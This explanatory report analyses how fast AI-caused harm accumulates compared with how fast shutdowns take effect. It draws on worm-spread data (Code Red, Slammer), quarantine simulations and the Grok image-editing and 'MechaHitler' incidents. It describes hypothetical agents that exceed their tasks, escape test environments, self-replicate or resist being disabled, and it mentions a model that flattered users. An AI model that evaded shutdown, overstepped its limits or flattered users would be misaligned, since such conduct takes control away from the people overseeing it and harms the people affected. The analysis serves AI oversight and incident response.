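# How fast AI-caused harm spreads compared with how fast a shutdown takes effect

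## What a shutdown has to stop, and the steps it takes

The total damage from a harmful AI system depends on how fast the harm accumulates and how long it takes a person or an automatic rule to stop the system. Both vary widely. A chatbot that gives bad advice does harm one conversation at a time, while software that copies itself spreads faster the longer it runs. Stopping a system may take only one engineer with the right password, or it may require a court order.

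Shutdown means any deliberate act that stops a harmful AI activity, from cancelling one action to withdrawing a model from all its users. The usual term in public debate is "kill switch", which suggests a single device with a single owner. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that lawmakers are asking for such switches before it is clear who would pull them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, treats stopping as a legal and institutional practice in which the device is only one element. That view is useful for studying timing because a shutdown takes longer with each person who has to know about it or agree to it.

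### Who can switch off what

Most people reach AI through a hosted model, which they use over a network and which runs on servers that its developer or a cloud partner controls. Programs send requests to the model through an application programming interface (API), and each request is an API call. Whoever runs the servers can refuse one call, refuse every call from one customer, or take the model offline, so hosted models are the easy case for a shutdown. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, told *Scientific American* in Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial", a matter of unplugging a cable.

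An agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a mailbox, a payment account or a command line, so that it can take actions as well as produce text. A shutdown has to stop both the model and the ordinary program that carries out its requests, and two different firms often run them. To send an e-mail, for example, the model only emits a request, and the program, which holds the mailbox password, sends the message. Perez emphasizes this division because it shows how to halt an agent regardless of what the model produces, by revoking the program's credentials (its passwords and digital keys), closing its account or cutting its connection.

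Because of this division, one halt often leaves something running. If the developer stops the model, the program keeps running and may still carry out instructions the model has already issued. If the deployer (the business that put the agent to work) shuts down the program's server, the model stays available to everyone else who calls it, and the program can start again on another machine. If the deployer blocks one tool, the program may retry or reach the same result through a different tool.

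The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that define the model. Anyone can then run a copy, which that person can turn off but the developer cannot. The developer can take down its own download page, but this does not affect downstream copies, meaning those already held by someone other than the party ordering the shutdown. Vermeer points out that isolating or containing a system works only as long as the defenders know where it is running, and he describes a stop on a global scale as "an almost impossible thing to do".

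### Four scopes of shutdown

*AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 explainer by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, sorts the possible stops by intervention level. The levels run from the hardware and physical infrastructure under an AI system to the software and communications through which it acts. Each level has one or more intervention owners, the parties with technical control of the stop, and an owner need not be the company that built the AI. Intervention actions at each level can be narrow or broad. For example, a network operator can block one address or cut the connections among many, and a data centre operator can disconnect one chip or the whole site.

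An official can use the levels to work out whom to call. Scope, meaning how much activity stops, is more useful for comparing a shutdown with the harm it is meant to end. There are four scopes.

1. *Blocking one action.* A filter refuses a single API call, or a rule holds back a single payment. The agent and its owner otherwise carry on.
2. *Revoking one agent's or one customer's access.* The deployer cancels the agent's credentials, or the company hosting the model closes the customer's account.
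3. *Withdrawing a model.* The party that runs the servers takes the model away from all users, including the great majority who were doing nothing wrong with it.
4. *Cutting computing power or network.* A cloud operator, data-centre owner, network operator or electricity company disconnects the machines, along with whatever else was running on them.

Commercial products already cover the first two. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells one that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a company's whole account, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*.

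The right scope for a shutdown depends on what the responders know. If the host of a commercial model can identify a customer who is misusing it maliciously, closing that customer's account stops the misuse. An agent that has escaped its test environment without its operator noticing is harder to stop, and Feldgoise and colleagues expect that doing so would take a combination of broader stops and more coordination between owners. A broad stop helps when responders don't know the source of the harm, but it also disrupts more bystanders, so its owner may hesitate, which can delay the shutdown.

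Cutting the electricity is among the slowest ways to stop an AI system, though it is the one most people picture. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully do it quickly. Officials would first have to find the hardware, their legal authority to order the cutoff is uncertain, and on-site backup power can keep a data centre running after the grid connection fails. If the firms involved will not act voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues think a court order is the realistic route, and they call the power grid "at best a weak backstop".

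Several proposals would build the stop into the hardware instead. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists chip kill-switches and limits on the connections between chips among the controls a data centre could have. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggests to Hall a chip that works only while it receives an authorising message every minute. Such a chip would stop within about a minute once people withheld the message, but this wouldn't limit how long they took to decide to withhold it. Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found none in force that reaches the computing hardware or its power supply.

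### The four parts of shutdown latency

Shutdown latency is the time from the first harmful act until the activity has ceased. It has four parts, which follow one another and add up:

- *Detection time* runs from the first harmful act until someone, or a monitoring system, flags it.
- *Decision time* runs from the flag until someone with authority, or an automatic rule, orders a stop.
- *Execution time* runs from the order until the first systems stop.
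- *Propagation time* runs from the first systems stopping until the last reachable one has stopped.

In a hypothetical incident, an online retailer runs four copies of an agent that answers customers' email. After a faulty update at 14:00, every reply includes another customer's name, address and order history, and each copy sends three replies a minute. At 14:22, a program that samples outgoing mail raises an alarm. The engineer on duty confirms from the logs that the alarm is real, then looks for the manager authorized to take the service offline. He gives the order at 14:40. She revokes the agents' access to the mail server, and the first copy stops at 14:43. The other three keep sending until 14:51, when the temporary passes that the mail server still accepts from them expire.

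| Part | Clock times | Minutes | Faulty replies sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 14:00 to 14:22 | 22 | 264 |
| Decision | 14:22 to 14:40 | 18 | 216 |
| Execution | 14:40 to 14:43 | 3 | 36 |
| Propagation | 14:43 to 14:51 | 8 | 72 |
| Shutdown latency | 14:00 to 14:51 | 51 | 588 |

Suppose the retailer now buys a switch that stops all four copies the instant the manager gives the order. It would prevent 108 of the 588 faulty replies. Keeping the old switch but halving detection and decision time would prevent 240. These figures assume a steady rate of faulty replies. If the rate rose over time, each minute saved would prevent more of them. The proportions are invented, and in a real incident any of the four parts might take the longest, but a measurement of how quickly a switch works covers only the last two.

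*Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, names six properties that make a system hard to turn off, and most of them mainly affect one part of a shutdown. Imperceptibility delays detection, because people fail to notice the system's power or its harmful direction. Dependence lengthens the decision, because people who rely on the system have reason to oppose switching it off. Defence, which is anything the system or its allies can use against an attempt to disable it, obstructs execution. Robustness and expansionism lengthen propagation, because a system with many redundant or self-replicating components can't be stopped at any single point. The sixth property, rapidity, shortens the time available for all four parts.

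The decision is the step in a shutdown that engineering can speed up least, unless an automatic rule gives the order. Feldgoise and colleagues list what an official must find out before ordering a stop: where the incident originates, which intervention will halt it with the least disruption, who owns that intervention and how to reach them. In *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, the campaign group ControlAI suggests that a developer who spots a serious problem in another company's system could need hours, days or longer to find the right people there and persuade them. The obstacle is clear, but the length of the delay is an advocate's guess with no measurement behind it.

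Even inside one company, it may be hard to tell who has the authority to stop an AI system. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applied hazard-analysis methods from older safety-critical industries to a typical AI developer, reconstructed from public documents. Those documents describe an authority to pause, restrict or reroute AI activity but don't name who holds it, though the companies may well have someone in mind. The paper defines losing control as being unable to halt AI-made changes soon enough to prevent serious harm, so a stop that works perfectly but comes too late counts as a failure.

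Propagation ends when the last reachable copy stops, but it may take some time to confirm this. *Agentic RDZ* (2026), a study of AI agents that detect and respond to radio interference, splits its response loop into detection, decision, actuation and verification, and uses a separate measurement for verification. In the retailer's case, the engineer might watch the outgoing mail until 15:00 before she is confident that every copy has stopped. Those nine minutes add no faulty replies and do not count towards the latency, but without them she would not know about a fifth copy that someone had started on a test server and forgotten.

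### Which event starts the clock

Harm starts with the first harmful act, but legal deadlines usually start later, when a company learns of a problem or receives an order. Perez describes several such deadlines that are now law. Under the European Union's AI Act, a provider that becomes aware of a serious incident has up to fifteen days to report it to the authorities, or ten if someone has died. The provider doesn't have to have stopped anything by then. When a national authority orders a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the Act's rules, it gives the company at most fifteen working days to comply. Once a provider knows that a customer has altered a system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-made, California's AI Transparency Act gives the provider ninety-six hours to revoke the customer's licence.

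Suppose the retailer's alarm had never sounded. A customer complains to a regulator, who at 11:00 the next morning orders the retailer to stop the agents within one hour. The retailer stops all four at 11:40, which is 40 minutes after the order but 21 hours and 40 minutes after the first faulty reply. By then the agents have sent 15,600 faulty replies, 480 of them after the order. A stricter deadline could have prevented at most those 480, about 3 per cent of the total. The same arithmetic applies to the deadlines in proposed shutdown laws.

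Technical measurements can mislead in the same way. *AIR* (2026), which describes a system for containing and repairing AI agents' mistakes while they work, reports a "check time" that begins when one of the system's rules is triggered. The figure therefore excludes anything harmful the agent did before then. *AIR* also warns against comparing its numbers with the usual security statistics, because those cover a whole breach and often span days to months, while its own cover single steps in an agent's work.

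The first harmful act is sometimes hard to date. Perez describes an assistant that drifts beyond its task one reasonable-looking step at a time. No single step would justify a stop, and the harm shows only when the steps are considered together. Detection time then depends on the point at which an investigator later decides the harm began.

### What remains after the stop

An act is irreversible if its effect remains after the system that did it has stopped. For example, if an agent posts a company's master password on a public website, the people who read it still know the password after the agent is switched off.

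Residual harm is harm that continues after a shutdown has taken full effect. Perez imagines an agent that diverts electricity from the desalination plants supplying most of a country's drinking water. After someone halts the agent, the plants take days to regain their capacity, and the population has no other supply in the meantime. Residual harm can also come from work the agent has handed to others, such as a payment it scheduled at a bank, which goes out the next morning unless someone cancels it. Stopping an agent and repairing the damage are separate abilities. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) models them separately even for the most extreme risks, with one quantity for society's capacity to interrupt AI systems and another for its capacity to recover afterwards.

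How much a faster shutdown helps therefore depends on whether the irreversible harm comes from many small acts or one large one. The retailer's 588 faulty replies were each a small act, so stopping ten minutes sooner would have spared some of the customers. After a single large act, a faster shutdown prevents none of the harm. In another of Perez's scenarios, an agent sells off its owner's investments faster than the owner can read the confirmations, and unwinding the completed trades is slow, costly and incomplete. Only the narrowest scope of shutdown helps there, a limit on what the agent may sell without asking, and it has to be in place before the first sale.

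## How delay turns into harm

The amount of harm prevented by shutting down one minute sooner depends on how the harm grows over time. For some harms, that amount is the same however long the shutdown takes. For others, it climbs steeply and then falls to zero, and for a few it is zero from the start.

### Four curves

The retailer's email agents sent a constant r = 12 faulty replies a minute while all four copies were running, so a shutdown delay of T minutes led to H = rT faulty replies. Each minute cut from the delay prevents 12 of them, whether the shutdown takes ten minutes or ten hours, as long as the agents would still have had emails to answer in that minute.

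Harm doubles at regular intervals when it produces more of itself, as when each copy of a program makes further copies. The total after T minutes is H = H₀ × 2^(T/d), where H₀ is the harm at the start and d is the doubling time in minutes. Stopping a minute sooner leaves H₀ × 2^((T−1)/d), which reduces the harm by H × (1 − 2^(−1/d)). With a doubling time of 37 minutes, the last minute always accounts for about 1.9 per cent of the total, so the harm added in that minute doubles with every 37 minutes of delay.

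If harm doubles every 37 minutes, a 30-minute delay multiplies the initial harm by 2^(30/37), or about 1.75. A delay of 5 hours 34 minutes, an interval from the July 2026 intrusion at the AI platform Hugging Face, multiplies it by 2^(334/37), or about 520. The last minute of the longer delay adds roughly 300 times as much harm as the last minute of the shorter one. Under this formula, a faster stop always reduces harm, however long the delay, which strongly suggests that the formula can't hold for long.

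In practice a spreading harm runs out of targets. Let i be the share of targets it has reached, and β the number of new ones that each affected target reaches per minute while nearly all are still free. Only contacts with free targets, a share of 1 − i, add anything, so i grows at the rate βi(1 − i). The solution is the logistic curve,

i = e^(β(t − m)) / (1 + e^(β(t − m))),

where t is the time elapsed and m is the moment at which the harm has reached half its targets. Early on, 1 − i is almost 1 and the curve is simply the doubling curve, with d = ln 2 / β. With N targets in all, a minute less delay saves about Nβi(1 − i). This peaks at Nβ/4 when half the targets are affected, then falls towards zero at saturation, the point at which the harm has reached nearly everything it can reach. After that a faster stop prevents no new cases. It may still be worth having if the affected targets go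 on doing damage, because N busy targets produce harm at a constant rate.

If a single irreversible act does harm A and nothing harmful comes before it, H = A whatever T is. Often, though, there is an earlier harmful step. For example, an intruder who means to publish a company's secrets first has to find them. If that takes w minutes, the harm from publication is zero for any T below w and A for any T above it. Responding one minute sooner then prevents that harm only if the team would otherwise have been less than a minute late. Responders rarely know w, but if it is equally likely to fall at any point in a ten-hour window, each minute they save within that window prevents A/600 of harm on average. They can therefore plan as if harm accumulated at a constant rate during the window.

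### A worked example

Suppose 100 machines are running a harmful program, the number doubles every 37 minutes at first, and 360,000 machines are open to it.

| Delay | Machines affected if doubling never slowed | Machines affected on the logistic curve | Saved by stopping one minute sooner (logistic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 175 | 175 | 3 |
| 5 h 34 min | 52,200 | 45,600 | 740 |
| 7 h 17 min | 359,000 | 180,000 | 1,690 |
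| 10 hours | 7.6 million | 343,700 | 290 |
| 12 hours | 72 million | 358,200 | 34 |

A team that cuts half an hour from its response saves 75 machines if it used to take 30 minutes, about 18,100 if it used to take 5 hours 34 minutes, and about 1,300 if it used to take 12 hours. A deadline that moved a slow organisation from 12 hours to 11 and a half would look like progress but achieve very little, because the spread has already slowed by then. Moving a fast organisation from 30 minutes to zero would also achieve very little, because the spread has not yet picked up speed.

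### Code Red and Slammer

The best measurements of such curves come from computer worms, which are programs that copy themselves across a network without human help. Worms are also the closest measured precedent for AI software that copies itself.

Code Red, which broke into servers running Microsoft's IIS web software in July 2001, followed two of the curves in turn. Each copy picked its targets with a random-number generator, but in the first version every copy started the generator from the same value, so they all tried the same addresses. *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) describes the resulting spread as linear, and it never reached many machines. A second version, which corrected the generator and changed little else, began to spread on 19 July. *Code-Red* (Moore, Shannon and Brown, 2002) reports that it reached more than 359,000 machines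 in under 14 hours and peaked at over 2,000 new ones a minute, based on the worm's probes to a large block of unused addresses.

Published figures for Code Red's doubling time disagree. The usual one, 37 minutes, comes from later papers on another worm. Staniford and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to one site's records and got β = 1.8 per hour, which implies doubling every 23 minutes. The fit in *Code-Red* uses 1.6 per hour, which implies 26 minutes. At 1.6 per hour, an infected machine takes about 37 minutes on average to find its next victim, so the usual figure may be that interval and not a doubling time. Over a delay of 5 hours 34 minutes, growth at 1.8 per hour would multiply the harm by about 22,000 if targets did not run out first, compared with about 520 if the harm doubled every 37 minutes. Estimates of harm based on a doubling time are likely to have errors of this size after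 a few hours.

Slowing the spread has an equally large effect in reducing the harm. When Code Red became active again on 1 August, many owners had repaired their servers, and Staniford and colleagues fitted a β of only 0.7 per hour. At that rate, the same delay multiplies the harm by about 50.

The Slammer worm, released on 25 January 2003, spread too fast for anyone to respond. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take one second, during the first minute. The worm infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 in all. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) attributes this speed to a small technical difference from Code Red, an earlier worm. Code Red had to open a connection to each address and wait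 for an answer, so it managed about 11 probes a second. Slammer fitted into a single packet that needed no reply, so an infected machine could send about 4,000 a second on average. After roughly three minutes, the worm was using so much of the network's capacity that it slowed its own growth.

People responded quickly by ordinary standards. Within an hour many sites were blocking Slammer's traffic, which was unusually easy to recognise and could be dropped without disrupting much else. Blocking relieved the congestion but did nothing to limit infections, because the worm had already reached almost every machine it could. The logistic curve had flattened well before then, so blocking the traffic within half an hour would have left the same number of machines infected. At its initial pace, Slammer would have spread from one machine to 75,000 in little more than two minutes.

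Staniford and colleagues had predicted worms of this kind the year before, and thought they could be faster still. A worm that searches at random spends most of its time reaching its first ten thousand or so machines. In the worked example, growth from 100 machines to 10,000 takes about four of the seven hours before the halfway point, when a shutdown would be effective and cause little disruption. A worm that started from a prepared list of targets would skip those hours. In Staniford and colleagues' simulation, a worm with such a list, faster probing and less duplicated effort reached nearly all of 300,000 machines in roughly 15 minutes. They estimated that a worm with a complete list could do it in under thirty seconds.

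Two years later, Staniford, Moore and colleagues (2004), in *The Top Speed of Flash Worms*, called that last estimate far too slow. Their simulated worm reached 95 per cent of a million machines in 510 milliseconds. The simulation used measured network delays, but nobody had reported a real worm of this type. A human responder could not interrupt spread at that speed, so it would be equivalent to a single irreversible act.

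### How fast a quarantine has to be

In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003) studied how quickly a defence must react to contain a given worm. They simulated 360,000 vulnerable machines scattered among the 4.3 billion possible internet addresses of the time. Each infected machine probed ten random addresses a second and immediately infected any vulnerable machine it found. Reaction time was the time needed to detect the infection, tell every participant and switch on the block. They ran each setting at least 100 times and recorded the share of machines infected after 24 hours, which they estimated was the minimum time specialists would need to produce a cure.

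Luck affects how far a worm spreads early on, so a defence designed for the average outbreak would fail regularly. Each defence was therefore judged by the 95th percentile of the simulation runs, not the average. With no defence, the worm had infected 55 per cent of vulnerable machines on average after four hours, but up to 80 per cent at the 95th percentile.

The simulation compared address blacklisting with content filtering. Blacklisting blocks traffic from machines known to carry the worm, so each newly infected machine has to be added to the list. Content filtering blocks any traffic that contains the worm's recognisable code, so one alert covers every copy. In an AI shutdown, blacklisting resembles closing accounts one at a time, and filtering resembles a rule that refuses the harmful request whoever sends it.

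Blacklisting had to react within 20 minutes, and filtering within two hours, to hold infections to 1 per cent. Both figures assume that every machine on the internet takes part. The 20-minute limit follows from the model's settings. An infected machine making ten probes a second finds a vulnerable one every 2³² / (10 × 360,000) seconds, or just under 20 minutes. If defenders cut it off sooner than that, it infects less than one other machine on average and the outbreak dies out. The worm eventually reaches everything if they take longer, even if they keep adding to the list. It did so within the day when the reaction time was two hours or more.

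The simulation's settings imply that the worm doubled every 14 minutes, faster than the 23 to 37 minutes in published estimates for Code Red. With the measured values of β, the blacklisting limit would be 33 to 37 minutes.

A worm that probes ten times faster leaves a tenth of the time to respond. At 100 probes a second, keeping infections to 10 per cent required blacklisting within 3 minutes or filtering within 18. (Elsewhere the paper gives 18 minutes for a 1 per cent limit. The 10 per cent version is more likely right, since two hours at ten probes a second scales down to 12 minutes at 100.) At 1,000 probes a second, filtering had to begin within 2 minutes. A procedure that includes finding a manager can't meet that deadline, and Moore and colleagues concluded that detection and reaction would both have to be automatic.

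The researchers then dropped the assumption that everyone takes part. Using a real map of the internet's 11,582 separately run networks, they placed filters with a two-hour reaction time at different points, and found that the choice of networks mattered much more than the number. When three quarters of the networks filtered traffic at the edge of their customers' systems, the worm still infected more than 25 per cent of vulnerable machines. Filters at the 20 best-connected networks, which carry other networks' traffic as well as their own, limited the worm to a minority of vulnerable machines, and filters at the top 40 kept it below 5 per cent.

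Against a worm making 100 probes a second, even a defence across the 100 best-connected networks could not keep infections below 18 per cent, however fast it reacted. The text of *Internet Quarantine* says the defence missed only 0.3 per cent of paths, but that figure is for paths between networks; the paper's table gives 1.1 per cent for paths between individual machines. When a defence has gaps, reacting faster helps only up to a point, after which the gaps themselves have to be closed.

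### Blocking part of the spread

The size of gap that a shutdown can tolerate follows from one number. Say each copy makes R new ones before it stops, and a partial shutdown blocks a share b of these attempts. Each copy then produces R(1 − b) successors, and after n rounds there are (R(1 − b))ⁿ times as many as at the start. The number shrinks only if R(1 − b) is below 1, which means

b > 1 − 1/R.

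If each copy produces four successors on average (R = 4), a shutdown must block more than 75 per cent of them for the outbreak to shrink. Starting from 100 copies, a shutdown that blocks 70 per cent leaves each copy with an average of 1.2 successors, and the tenth round has about 620 copies. Blocking 80 per cent reduces the average to 0.8, so the tenth round has about 11 copies and the outbreak ends after about 400 new ones.

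Epidemiologists use the same formula to calculate how many people a vaccination campaign must protect. *Herd Immunity to Ebolaviruses Is Not a Realistic Target* gives thresholds of 67 per cent for R = 3, 90 per cent for R = 10 and 95 per cent for R = 20, assuming that protection always works. For an imperfect vaccine, *Determining Herd Immunity Thresholds for Hepatitis A Virus Transmission* divides the threshold by the vaccine's efficacy, 95 per cent in that case. By the same rule, a filter that catches 95 per cent of attempts would need to cover about 79 per cent of the spread at R = 4. At R = 20 it would need to cover all of it, and even then the number of copies would only hold steady. The formula's main assumption, according to the hepatitis study, is that everyone mixes evenly with everyone else. Connections on the internet are uneven, which is why 40 well-chosen networks did better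 than thousands of ordinary ones.

R rises with shutdown latency, because a copy that survives longer makes more copies. If a copy needs 20 minutes to make another and defenders need 80 minutes to find and stop each one, each copy makes four more, so R is 4. Defenders can end the growth by stopping each copy within 20 minutes, by blocking three quarters of the attempts to copy, or by stopping copies within 40 minutes and blocking just over half of the attempts. If nobody cleans up an infected machine for 24 hours, R for the simulated Code Red is about 72, and defenders must block 98.6 per cent of attempts. At 100 probes a second, they must block 99.9 per cent, more than the top 100 networks could block.

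A block that falls short of the threshold can still help a lot. Where copies persist, blocking half the spread doubles the doubling time. If the doubling time rises from 37 minutes to 74, growth over 5 hours 34 minutes falls from a factor of 520 to a factor of 23. The slower growth gives responders more time to stop it.

Deleting most copies gains little time if the survivors can keep multiplying. Removing 99 per cent of them sets growth back by log₂ 100, or 6.6 doublings, which is about four hours at 37 minutes per doubling. Code Red came close to such a purge because its author had programmed it to stop spreading at midnight on 19 July. Some machines had wrong clocks, and according to Staniford and colleagues, these machines kept the worm alive until the date when it could spread again. Moore, Shannon and Brown counted about 275,000 addresses spreading it by the end of 1 August.

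### Adding the harm that remains

The four curves count harm up to the moment the activity ceases. Residual harm comes on top, and it has two components that respond differently to speed:

Total harm = H(T) + F + kH(T).

F is a fixed amount that no longer depends on when the shutdown happens, such as the damage from a secret already published. It adds to the total but does not change the value of stopping a minute sooner. kH(T) covers aftermath that grows with the number of victims, such as repairs, and it multiplies the value of each minute by 1 + k. In the worked example, if each affected machine takes two hours to clean, stopping a minute sooner at 5 hours 34 minutes spares 740 machines and saves 1,480 hours of cleaning.

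The aftermath of these worms lasted much longer than the outbreaks. *Internet Quarantine* reports that most of the machines vulnerable to Code Red remained so until sixteen days later, and thousands still were after six weeks. CodeRedII, a different worm that used the same flaw that August, installed a backdoor that let anyone control the machine later. Slammer installed no backdoor, but *Inside the Slammer Worm* points out that a cleverer version could have gone silent after ten minutes. Investigators would then probably have needed hours or days to identify the attack, and might never have found many of the infected machines. In that case F and k would be large and nobody would know their size.

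### What the curves leave out

All four curves treat the rate of harm as a fixed property of the system that causes it. Zou, Gong and Towsley (2002) argued in *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis* that Code Red's rate changed during the day. The worm's own traffic overloaded some network equipment, which slowed its search for new machines. People also noticed the worm and disconnected infected machines or repaired vulnerable ones before it reached them. Their model therefore lowers β as infections rise and removes both infected and vulnerable machines as awareness spreads. Unlike the plain logistic curve, it reproduces a drop in the worm's activity over the last hours of 19 July.

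The two models give different estimates of how far the worm had spread by 19:00 Universal Time. Staniford and colleagues concluded that it had reached nearly every server it could, while Zou and colleagues put the share at about 60 per cent. If Zou and colleagues are right, a shutdown that evening would still have protected a large number of machines, whereas the simpler curve implies that few were left to protect. Zou and colleagues chose their model's parameters to match the Code Red data, so its close fit is weaker evidence than it looks. But the mechanisms they added are plainly real, and a logistic curve fitted to the early hours will tend to overstate the final harm.

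Defenders adapt unevenly. Moore, Shannon and Brown tested a random sample of 10,000 machines previously infected by the Code Red worm every day. In the last week of July, despite heavy news coverage and a known date for the worm's return, the number of repaired machines rose by only about 1.5 per cent a day. Once the worm was spreading again, the repaired share rose from 32 to 64 per cent. The logistic equation does not account for people who wait until the damage resumes before repairing their machines.

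H also has to be a count of something, and the obvious choice, the number of infected machines, may miss what people care about. Code Red infected more than four times as many machines as Slammer. Yet Slammer, which carried no destructive code, led to cancelled flights, disabled part of Bank of America's cash-machine network and knocked out the data-entry terminals of the emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington. Measuring both worms on the same scale requires deciding how many infected office computers equal one lost emergency call, and there is no agreed number.

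## Harm spread by calls to a hosted model

A harmful answer from a chatbot does not produce further harmful answers, so harm from a hosted model usually follows the straight line H = rT rather than doubling like a worm. The line can still be very steep, because one version of a model serves all its users at once. Pharmacists also make mistakes, but different pharmacists make different ones. If a thousand people each asked a different pharmacist about a drug, a few would get a wrong answer, whereas most of them may get the same wrong answer within a minute from a single faulty model.

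The fault may be in the model's weights, as with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI reversed in April 2025 because it flattered users. It may also be in the instructions that the developer adds to every conversation, or in the software around the model. Misuse also reaches a large scale when someone discovers a harmful request that the model does not refuse and other people copy it.

A simple product estimates the damage:

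harmful outputs = calls per minute × harmful share × minutes.

The harmful share is the fraction of calls whose output does harm. If a model receives a million calls a minute and the harmful share is one in 100,000, it produces 10 harmful outputs a minute, 300 in half an hour and 14,400 in a day.

### Current volumes

A million calls a minute is a round assumption, but it is close to usage figures from late 2026. *State of AI 2026* (2026), published by OpenRouter, a service through which developers reach models from dozens of companies, counts 209 billion requests to the service from December 2025 through November 2026, or about 400,000 a minute on average. The current rate is higher than that average because traffic grew during the year. In the last full week of November, the service handled 250 trillion tokens, the word fragments in which companies measure traffic.

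Converting tokens to calls requires an average call size. In October, calls from accounts that behaved like agents averaged 86,200 tokens, and calls from accounts that behaved like people averaged about 3,500. In November, agent-like accounts made 21 per cent of calls and used 79 per cent of tokens. These figures imply an average of about 23,000 tokens per call across all accounts, and therefore about 1.1 million calls a minute in late November.

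Rijo (2026) reports in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that Google's model APIs handle nearly 32 billion tokens a minute. At 23,000 tokens per call, that is about 1.4 million calls a minute. The number would range from 370,000 if every call were as large as an agent's to 9.1 million if every call were as small as a person's.

OpenAI publishes the number of users rather than the number of calls. *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Adam Fry, who leads the consumer version of ChatGPT, said it had grown from 1 billion to 1.2 billion users in two months. *OpenAI* (ClawBeat, 2026), a summary of the same interview, adds that these are weekly users and that they generate 1.5 billion images a week, or about 149,000 a minute.

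| Traffic | Calls per minute | Harmful per minute at 1 in 100,000 | In half an hour | In a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed volume | 1,000,000 | 10 | 300 | 14,400 |
| OpenRouter, average over the year | 400,000 | 4 | 120 | 5,800 |
| OpenRouter, late November | 1.1 million | 11 | 330 | 15,800 |
| Google's model APIs, October | 1.4 million | 14 | 420 | 20,200 |
| ChatGPT, images only | 149,000 | 1.5 | 45 | 2,100 |

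The OpenRouter and Google rows each combine several models, so a fault in one version would reach only part of the traffic. In the first week of December 2025, the most used model on OpenRouter handled 12 per cent of the tokens. A faulty model with that share of late November's calls would produce about 1.3 harmful outputs a minute. More than one company might have to act to stop it, because open-weight models now handle most of OpenRouter's tokens and several providers often serve the same model.

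As traffic grows, the same delay in shutting down a model allows more harm. Google's API traffic rose by 40 per cent in three months. If calls stayed the same size, a half-hour fault in October did 40 per cent more harm than the same fault in July.

### Grok's image edits

The best-measured case of mass harm from a hosted model involved Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns the social network X. In late December 2025, users began asking Grok's account on X to undress the people in other users' photographs, and the account posted the edited images publicly.

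The rate of calls to Grok varied. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, or about 340 a minute, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days, or about 24 a minute. Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini on 31 December, and each public result showed other users what they could ask for. When harmful outputs attract more requests in this way, the rate of harm rises over time, so an early stop prevents more harm than an estimate based on a constant rate would suggest.

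The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, estimates in *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised, photorealistic images in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January, or 190 a minute. The Center drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok produced in that period, and an AI classifier marked 12,995 of the sample, or 65 per cent, as sexualised and photorealistic. In 101 of the sampled images the person appeared to be a child, which scales up to about 23,000 images.

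The images were public, so detection was not the main delay. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that by 3 January Grok's account had posted an admission of "lapses in safeguards". The account carries both the chatbot's replies and the company's statements, so the post doesn't prove that xAI's staff had recognised the problem. X first restricted the feature on 8 January (9 January according to the Center), limiting image creation on the platform to paying users. If the average pace held, Grok produced about 1.4 million sexualised images in the five days between the admission and the restriction.

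The second restriction came on 14 January, when X stopped all users, paying or not, from using Grok's account to edit images of real people into revealing clothing, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. A separate block on generating such images applied only where they were illegal. Conger and colleagues found that the account then largely ignored requests to show people in bikinis but still produced images of them in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. Neither restriction covered Grok's own app or website, and Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that the app could still undress real people in images. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described explicit images still on Grok's platform.

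The first measure to slow the surge came about ten days after it began and the second after about sixteen, and even then the shutdown was partial.

### Sixteen hours in July 2025

An earlier Grok failure has a well-defined duration but no count of harmful outputs. On 8 July 2025 the chatbot's account posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes a statement in which xAI said the faulty update had been live for 16 hours. Maginative reports that it started at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, so it would have ended at about 3 p.m. the next day. In the worked example, a 16-hour fault would produce 9,600 harmful outputs.

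Accounts of the cause differ. xAI blamed outdated code upstream of the language model, not the model itself. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, that code made Grok susceptible to extremist views in users' posts. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, points to an instruction xAI added over the 4 July weekend, which told the chatbot not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Musk wrote on 12 July that he had spent hours trying to fix the problem through the instructions, but that too much "garbage" was coming from the underlying model.

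How quickly a developer can remove a fault depends on where it is. If it is in the instructions or the code, the developer can delete a line or reverse a change and leave the model running. If it is in the weights, the developer has to take the service offline or return to an older model, provided a suitable one exists. The 16 hours therefore measure how long the update stayed live, which may differ from how long the model remained prone to such replies.

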